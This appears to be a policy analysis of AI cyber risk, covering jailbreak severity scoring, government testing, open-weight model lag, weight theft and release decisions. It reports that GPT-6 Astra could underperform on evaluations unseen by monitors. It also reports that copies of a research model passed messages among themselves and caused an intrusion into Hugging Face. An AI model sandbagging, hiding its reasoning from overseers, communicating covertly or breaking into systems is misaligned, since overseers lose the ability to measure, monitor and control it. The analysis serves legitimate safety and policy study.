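Anthropic also applies the scale to its Log4Shell example, imagining a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw. In December 2021, before any other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. The jailbreak might still score low for breadth if it worked only on that flaw. But the flaw was critical, hard to find and present in an enormous amount of software, and output of that kind justifies raising the final level.

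If someone uses the same jailbreak today and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak falls to level 0 and the other axes don't need to be scored.

### Who does the scoring?

Anthropic says other models could do everything that Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to do. If that is right, the technique added no capability, and the jailbreak that led to the model's withdrawal was at level 0 on the scale. That score would support the position that the scale's main author took in the dispute. This is a reason to care about who decides the scores, although it doesn't make the scale wrong, and measuring danger by uplift is sensible.

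At present, developers mostly judge for themselves how severe the flaws in their safeguards are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and reports that even with those connections, developers dispute how severe its findings are and decide for themselves when to fix the flaws. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors running the system that scores their own vulnerabilities.

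The rule against lowering a level gives only limited protection, because it applies after someone has scored the four axes. A developer who wants a low rating can give a low score for capability gain, and a zero there overrides everything else. That score is also the hardest for an outsider to check, because checking it requires running the jailbreak against a range of other models, and the developer may not want to share the jailbreak.

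A dangerous jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if one trusted researcher has reported it in confidence, but gets the maximum score if somebody posts it online. This scoring is reasonable for deciding what to fix immediately, but less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe to sell, because an attacker may find the same jailbreak independently.

Resilient Cyber draws warnings for the jailbreak scale from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a well-known severity score for software flaws. CVSS rates how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer matters. CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap because it does not account for where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do little damage, while the same jailbreak on an agent with access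 to a company's live systems could be disastrous.

The draft also doesn't settle what a government should do at each level. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid or banking system. But the draft doesn't propose a level at which officials would be justified in recalling a model, although a disagreement about that prompted the scale.

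### Has the industry adopted it?

By September 2026, developers had not agreed on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. At the start of that month, OpenAI was still "working with industry partners to define a common jailbreak rating system". When it published Astra's test results two days later, it used two questions of its own, one about prohibited behaviour and the other about the skill that remained after a jailbreak.

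The two approaches could rate the same jailbreak differently. OpenAI's questions compare a jailbroken model with the company's policies and with the same model's normal ability, while Anthropic's first axis compares it with everything else an attacker could use. A jailbreak that got a frontier model to do prohibited but commonplace work might therefore count as a finding for OpenAI but be at level 0 for Anthropic.

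OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, has a rival effort, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers AI weaknesses in general. Its founding members include people from NIST, CISA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's author thinks the jailbreak scale should move to a body like this, but is also one of those founding members.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but want an independent clearinghouse to apply it. This body would receive jailbreak reports all year, grade them, warn every affected developer at once and publish statistics on how quickly each developer fixes them. It would copy the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to that centre. The tool is at an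 early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

### Government testing before release

A week before Fable 5 went on sale, President Trump signed an executive order on how the government should deal with models like it. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber skill of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are skilled enough to be "covered frontier models".

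The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building would qualify. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14.

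The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later the government used export controls to take one off the market. Export controls rest on a different legal authority, so the two actions don't formally conflict, but developers could reasonably doubt how voluntary the scheme would be. A person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

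Some government testing was already routine. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. US officials had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Such testing evidently doesn't protect a developer from a recall if the developer and the government haven't agreed beforehand which failures would justify one.

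When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made further commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to the models and their safeguards, and provide technical staff to help. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the fixes so that officials can test them independently. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard.

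Access to safeguards is probably the most useful of these commitments, because the dispute over Fable 5 was about what its safeguards let through, and the benchmarking in the executive order measures only what a model can do. All the commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in law.

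According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary scheme in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what developers agree to when they join.

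## What safeguards on an API cannot reach

Classifiers, vetting and account reviews work only if attackers send their requests to the developer's computers. Attackers can avoid these safeguards by running a model on hardware they control. They might download an open-weight model, steal the weights of a protected one, or use a copy that someone trained on the protected model's answers. Open-weight models matter most now, because anyone can get them legally and for free.

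### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with it, close an attacker's account or withdraw the model when a problem turns up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Someone who runs the model privately can leave out any classifiers and can usually train it to stop refusing requests.

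Attackers may not need to alter an open-weight model to misuse it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face turned to during the intrusion into its systems, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. Its maker, Z.ai, added more protection to GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques still got past that protection between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while none of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published the comparison, competes with Z.ai, but AISI has no such interest and also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task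 but complied after a few more attempts.

Cost is not much of an obstacle either. An attempt at one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the Claude models of similar skill.

Running a model privately also hides the attacker from its developer. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain most from private AI agents that can help at every stage of a break-in. Anthropic discovered the spies and data thieves of 2026 partly because their use of Claude left records the company could examine. Similar groups that run their own models leave no such records with any developer, so published cases of misuse are probably a poor guide to how often attackers use private models.

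### How far behind are they?

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The estimate uses a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. That is between GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The leading closed models scored 171.

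Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The estimate also counts back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for more than a month. Counting from their release instead gives a lag of roughly four to six months, which agrees better with AISI's work.

AISI compares models by capability and release date. For its July estimate, it gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. It also ran each one ten times through a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the network. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

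In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open models and the frontier has "broadly held", while both have advanced.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4–7 months |
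| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (August) | GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months, counted to October |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 4–5 months, from the release dates |

The December result is a problem for anyone who wants to keep such skill from attackers. The US government had forced Mythos 5 off the market in June, and by November anyone could download Kimi, which did about as well on these tests. On one small network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. The test networks also had no human defenders. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done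 so.

The lag also varies by skill. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, well above the 73.1 per cent that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored in April. The lag looks longer in exploit writing. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it, while Astra scored 100 per cent in OpenAI's own tests.

### Why the gap on general benchmarks is shorter

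Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its general index. The cyber figure probably differs partly because it covers one day in October rather than an average over several months. GLM-5.3 was already ageing by that day, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out shortly afterwards.

There may also be a real difference between the two gaps. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber skill from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and Epoch's general estimate came too soon afterwards to show how long open models would take to catch up. Closed developers also block many answers that could help a competitor learn to write exploits, but hardly any that teach ordinary programming. These explanations are guesses, and they would be easier to check if Epoch calculated both gaps in the same way on the same date.

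### What can go into an open-weight model before release

Once a model's weights are published, only protections built into the weights remain. Filtering the training data can keep a model from learning precise facts, but it probably does much less to limit its ability to hack.

Developers can more easily avoid adding specialised skill, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, which remained good at finding flaws but was less good at exploiting them. An open-weight developer could do the same. Z.ai did the opposite with GLM-5.3, training it on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If a developer left out such training, someone with the weights could add it later, but would need suitable exercises, computing power and people who know how to run it.

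Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. Screening and monitoring help only if whoever runs the model keeps them on.

The company also delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It then published them under a licence that lets people use and alter them freely, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. A delay like this gives partners time to fix their own software, and it is the only form of access control that works for an open model. But two weeks is very short, and a longer delay would help more. It would also help to test, before release, what the model can do after someone trains away its refusals, because attackers will have that version.

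### Stolen weights

A thief who copied Mythos's weights would get a stronger model than any available to download, without waiting half a year. Developers can encrypt the weights, limit which staff and programs can read them, and watch for large transfers out of the data centre.

The size of a model's we files makes them harder to steal. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would fill about 320 gigabytes at one byte each. If a company with a model of that size blocked unexplained outgoing traffic above 2 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 160 days to copy the weights out. The limit can't be close to zero, because the company also has to send answers to its customers.

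There seems to be no publicly known theft of a current frontier model's weights from OpenAI or Anthropic. In the best-known leak, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta gave them to approved researchers in February 2023. That was a failure of vetting, which a developer can avoid by never handing out weights. But the absence of known thefts is weak evidence of security, since a spy agency that stole a model would keep quiet and the victim might never notice.

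The models are also becoming good at the kind of break-in needed to steal them, so a company's defences have to improve about as fast as its models do.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone without the weights can still imitate a protected model through distillation, which means sending it many prompts and training another model on the replies. The imitation is usually worse than the original, but making it costs much less than developing the same skills from scratch. It has none of the original's classifiers, and if its maker publishes the weights, anyone can download it.

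Developers make copying harder by hiding the model's reasoning, which is especially useful as training material, and by looking for accounts that work together. Anthropic's classifiers on Fable also block suspected attempts to copy it.

Copying happens, as the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in September shows. It is less clear how much copying has contributed to open-weight models. TheNote's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a summary of an Axios article, mentions researchers who suspect that Z.ai built GLM-5.2 partly from the answers of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Similarities in style or scores wouldn't prove their suspicion.

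Cyber safeguards give some protection against imitation, because a developer who trains a model on another model's outputs can't learn from an exploit that a classifier blocked. But the developer can still copy general programming skill, and the example of Opus 5 suggests that much of the ability to find software flaws comes with that skill.

### What is half a year worth?

If attackers can download a model with comparable skill after about half a year, safeguards on an API mainly delay them. The value of that delay depends on how many flaws defenders close before it ends. Someone has to find each flaw, report it, write a fix and send out an update, which users then have to install.

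Finding flaws is now quick. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) that year. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150 by another count, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to AI.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, but the total has grown. 1.4 per cent of 48,150 is about 670 flaws and 1.4 per cent of 100,222 is about 1,400, so defenders have twice as many exploited flaws to deal with. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, cautions against calculating this share at all, because part of the growth in the total comes from more organisations being able to issue CVE numbers.

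Fixing flaws is much slower, at least in open-source software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. At the start of November, the ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes.

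Outside reviewers are a bottleneck as well as maintainers. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws, of which outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Some reports also waste maintainers' time. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner.

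The ledger understates repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. By the end of November, the number of confirmed patches had also risen to 629, out of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). A rise that large within a month suggests that the ledger had lagged behind actual repairs. Even so, about 88 per cent of the flaws had no confirmed patch.

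A rough calculation suggests that the benefit of early access depends heavily on how many flaws maintainers fix. Suppose defenders with early access find 80 per cent of the flaws that a new model could find, maintainers fix 12 per cent of those before an open-weight model catches up, and 70 per cent of users install the fixes. The 12 per cent figure is close to Anthropic's November share, and the other two are invented. Early access would then remove 0.8 × 0.12 × 0.7, or about 7 per cent, of the danger. Finding every flaw would raise this only to 8 per cent, but doubling the share that maintainers fix would raise it to 13 per cent. The calculation treats all flaws as equally serious, so it understates the benefit if maintainers fix the worst first.

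To speed up repairs, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before the company publishes a flaw's details from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for others. This puts pressure on slow companies, but a volunteer with a hundred unread reports can't work three times as fast, and attackers can read the details too once Anthropic publishes them.

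### When the fix helps the attacker

A security fix protects the people who install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how quickly an attacker with an open-weight model could turn a fix into an exploit. Mozilla publishes changes to the Firefox browser's code before the update reaches users. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only what was public when each version came out. Each exploit let a web page read files on a visitor's computer.

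Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Setting up the experiment cost more than $100,000, which a criminal might not want to spend, though he could spread it over many attacks. The exploits for the most recent versions also depended on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The researchers spent about as much again on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed.

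Real attackers are also quick. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

OpenEMR, a free medical records system used by an estimated 100,000 providers, is a worrying example. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November, then set up vulnerable copies of the software as bait. Attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Baines doesn't say that they used AI, and they may not have needed it.

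A clinic that takes three months to install updates therefore gets little from a six-month lead at the frontier. If a restricted model finds a flaw in the clinic's software and the maintainer promptly publishes a fix, the clinic may be in more danger until it installs the update, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix. The lead most helps organisations that update automatically and makers of online services, who can repair their own servers without waiting for anyone else.

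### Is restriction futile?

Some people conclude that restricting the best models is pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren interprets the Five Eyes' June warning as an admission that governments can no longer reserve powerful hacking skill for people with good intentions, and agrees that "the genie is out of the bottle". Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed companies controlling them. On this view, attackers will use whatever they can download, while honest defenders deal with application forms and refusals.

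People who favour restriction accept that the skill will spread, which is why they want defenders to get the newest models first. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to give trusted defenders "a head start", and that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that comparable models "have now arrived". AISI likewise describes the gap as time to prepare.

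The argument that API safeguards are futile is strong for skills that open-weight models already have. Blocking a hosted model from finding a flaw that GLM-5.3 can find protects almost nobody, and it makes defenders' work harder. The argument is much weaker for the newest skills. Each generation of frontier models renews the lead over open-weight models, so an attacker who relies on downloads is always some months behind a defender with access to the frontier. Astra succeeded on a network where Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, which suggests that those months still matter. But the head start helps only defenders who get access and can act on what they find, and the record of repairs suggests that many can't act quickly enough.

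Nathan Lambert, a longtime advocate of open models, reconsidered their cyber risks in October after a wave of critical vulnerabilities. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he says AI's cyber risks are starting to materialise, but takes the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working. The same events fit either conclusion, since a burst of disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do or that both are finding more.

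So far the exploitation figures slightly favour the head start. VulnCheck has traced 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two, or about 0.5 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for vulnerabilities in general. But attackers may have ignored these flaws because they were obscure or hard to use, and they have had little time to exploit the newest ones.

Better data could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could take a sample of flaws that a restricted model found first and record when maintainers fixed each one, when most users had installed the fix, and when an open-weight model could first find the same flaw unaided. The delay gained by restricting the model was worthwhile if most users usually had the fix before an open-weight model could find the flaw. Otherwise, restriction achieved little for those flaws.

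Investigators of real break-ins could also record which model the attackers used, where the evidence survives. If most serious attackers already ran open-weight models, tighter checks on hosted models would do little to stop them. If they still preferred Claude or ChatGPT, that would mean the protected models offer something that open-weight models don't. Researchers also need to measure how much restrictions on access hinder defenders. A developer could give a random half of suitable applicants early access to a restricted model and compare how many serious flaws each half had fixed six months later.

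## Why developers who fear misuse release the models

OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that their strongest models could help people break into important computer systems, and have then sold those models to the public with safeguards. They believe a careful release does more good than withholding them. Some of their reasons are good, but several would justify a narrower release just as well.

### How a developer decides

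By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR. Under a typical framework, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Nine of the twelve set conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development.

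Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI can't sell a model with dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Because that standard isn't numerical, two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results meet it.

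In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now publishes regular reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the trust that oversees the company must also approve it.

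Anthropic's current policy has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns automated research. None is specifically about customers who use a model for cyber attacks, although an earlier version listed cyber operations among the threats it covered. Anthropic addresses this misuse in other documents, such as its usage policy.

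Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had given up hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself, though he credited it with admitting this openly. The policy still promises a delay in one case, when Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

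### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company was already tightening its research systems after its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. The new security work caused "great cost and delays", and monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

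OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later, 27 days after first concluding that Astra might be Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt even work that didn't appear to involve security.

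The framework evidently had some influence on OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that the company was preparing for a share sale, yet it still gave up weeks of training. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and decided that it had passed.

The capability tests may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that when its testers pushed Astra to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, the model could do so without the monitors noticing. This did not affect Astra's rating, since it scored high enough to be Critical. But a later model that concealed its skill could be rated below a threshold it had actually crossed. OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

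OpenAI has since applied the same kind of decision to earlier stages. In September it argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time that month, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (*Managing frontier AI risk*).

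### Testing the case for release

The developers' most general argument is that the models do a great deal of good. Anthropic said it aimed to get Fable 5's abilities to as many users as possible, as quickly as possible. This argument would hold even if the company earned nothing. It supports giving the public a strong model for programming, study and office work, but not including help with exploits. Delaying a release would also deprive people only of the improvement over the model they already have, and only for as long as the delay lasted.

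Some of the most impressive benefits don't depend on general release. Anthropic reported that its protein specialists sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, a restricted model they used inside the company. The public version launched with nearly all biology blocked.

Helping defenders is also a good reason to release models, whether or not it makes money, and OpenAI calls it "a central pillar" of its safety approach. But restricted release serves most of this purpose better, because it gives defenders the strongest tools before attackers have them. General release still helps maintainers and small firms that will never apply for access, provided the safeguards let them do useful security work.

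Developers also say they learn from real use, and OpenAI learned a lot this way from GPT-3. They can't learn all of this from vetted customers, who don't behave like criminals. However, the misuse they learn from often harms people with no connection to the company. Developers can also learn much of this from weaker models, as Anthropic did when it studied how spies and data thieves used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

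In 2025, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history" about its caution over GPT-2 and argued that its new account favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune (2025)). OpenAI may not get that kind of evidence about a hacking model until someone uses the model in an attack.

The argument that sales pay for safety research fails if the developer earns nothing. Safety work costs money, as OpenAI's monitoring bill shows, but the same revenue also pays for more capable models that need even more safety work. Developers can also earn money from restricted access, though probably less. The argument would be more convincing if they committed a fixed share of their sales to safety. As it is, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* noted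 that both companies published warnings about uncontrolled progress, released their most powerful models and filed to go public within two weeks.

The developers' main reason is their belief that others would build such models anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they do it matters enormously. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' hacking skill soon. Rivals do step in when a company refuses. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026)).

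This is a better argument for building a model than for releasing it. Suppose a model would do 10 units of good and 4 of harm each month, and a rival will release an equivalent in six months. Releasing now adds 60 units of good and 24 of harm. If the rival needs only two months, releasing now adds 20 units of good and 8 of harm. If the harm were 12 units a month, releasing would do more harm than good in both cases. An earlier release by the rival shrinks the net effect of releasing now, but can't change it from harmful to beneficial.

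The argument justifies release only if a careful developer with a leading product also makes other developers more careful. There is some evidence for this. GovAI counts eleven companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on those frameworks. But each strong release also gives competitors a reason to hurry. The AI safety researcher Samuel Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure as well as fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive was decisive in a particular release.

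### Release only to vetted users

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Limiting access is attractive mainly because a jailbreak is useless to someone who has no account. Classifiers on a public model have to work against anyone who can pay for it, whereas a developer with a few hundred known customers can watch them closely and call them if something looks odd. The public can still use older models.

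Vetting users before giving them a new model delays access for most people, who pose no danger. An accountant, for example, has to wait for a better model because it can also write exploits. Fable and Astra try to avoid this delay by giving the accountant the new model and withholding only its dangerous capabilities. Whether that is better than vetting everyone depends on how well the safeguards hold, and Britain's testers have repeatedly broken OpenAI's cyber safeguards.

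Anthropic has moved back towards its April position. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026)). In August the company had said it wouldn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The decision counts against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible, although the pause is only days old and hasn't yet put the company at much of a disadvantage.

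### Keep the strongest models internal, or stop training them

Some people want developers to go further. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (Astral Codex Ten) lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and AI protest groups among those working for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Fortune (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

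The strongest case for stopping is that every other policy works only if the developer can control what it has built. Checks on customers don't prevent a model from pursuing a goal nobody gave it. If researchers don't know how to prevent that, a stronger model makes the problem worse no matter who is allowed to use it.

Many employees at both companies share at least part of this view. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to use future frontier models only internally. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones, while others believed the problems could be fixed. Several employees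 said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also said the company might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed some training of a recent model to improve security.

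The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI's own findings about Astra fit one of the sources' claims, that the most advanced models reveal less of their reasoning to monitors.

The Hugging Face intrusion supports Anthropic's point about internal models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a research model the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. Copies of the model were leaving each other messages on an internal server as early as 12 May, during training. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant it was. An alert exposed the activity only on 19 July.

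Companies also use their internal models a great deal. Anthropic's staff used an unreleased system called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, work by agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Internal tools may have fewer restrictions than public products, so a malicious employee could do more with them. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers have controls that even their chief executives can't get around.

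Still, Anthropic's reply isn't an argument for release, because a model that is unsafe inside the company doesn't become safer when millions of other people can use it. Keeping the model internal prevents misuse by customers, but not theft, misuse by disloyal staff or harm from the model's own behaviour. Only stopping training deals with that behaviour at its source, and it also gives up whatever good the model would have done.

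### Open access for every defender

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same intrusion, that every defender needs broad access to AI. The best argument for this is that far more people want to fix software than attack it.

Suppose a new generation of models can find 1,000 serious flaws, and the defenders searching for them outnumber attackers 99 to 1. If they all have the same tools and work equally hard, attackers will find about 10 of the flaws first. Now suppose application forms and refusals leave only 9 defenders with good tools for every attacker, while the attackers use open-weight models. On these assumptions, restricting access lets attackers find about 100 of the flaws first, ten times as many as before.

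But open-weight models still lag behind the restricted ones in cyber skill, so attackers don't have the same tools in both cases. An attacker can also use a flaw immediately, while a defender who finds it first still has to wait for a fix. Delangue's position is therefore strongest for skills that downloadable models already have, and for incident response, where the defender doesn't have to wait for someone else to publish a fix.

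### Who pays for a mistake

A developer that releases a model too early receives the revenue, while hospitals, small firms and other victims bear most of the damage. Too much caution hurts defenders and other people who would have benefited from the model, but this harm is harder to see because nobody can point to the break-in that a better tool would have prevented.

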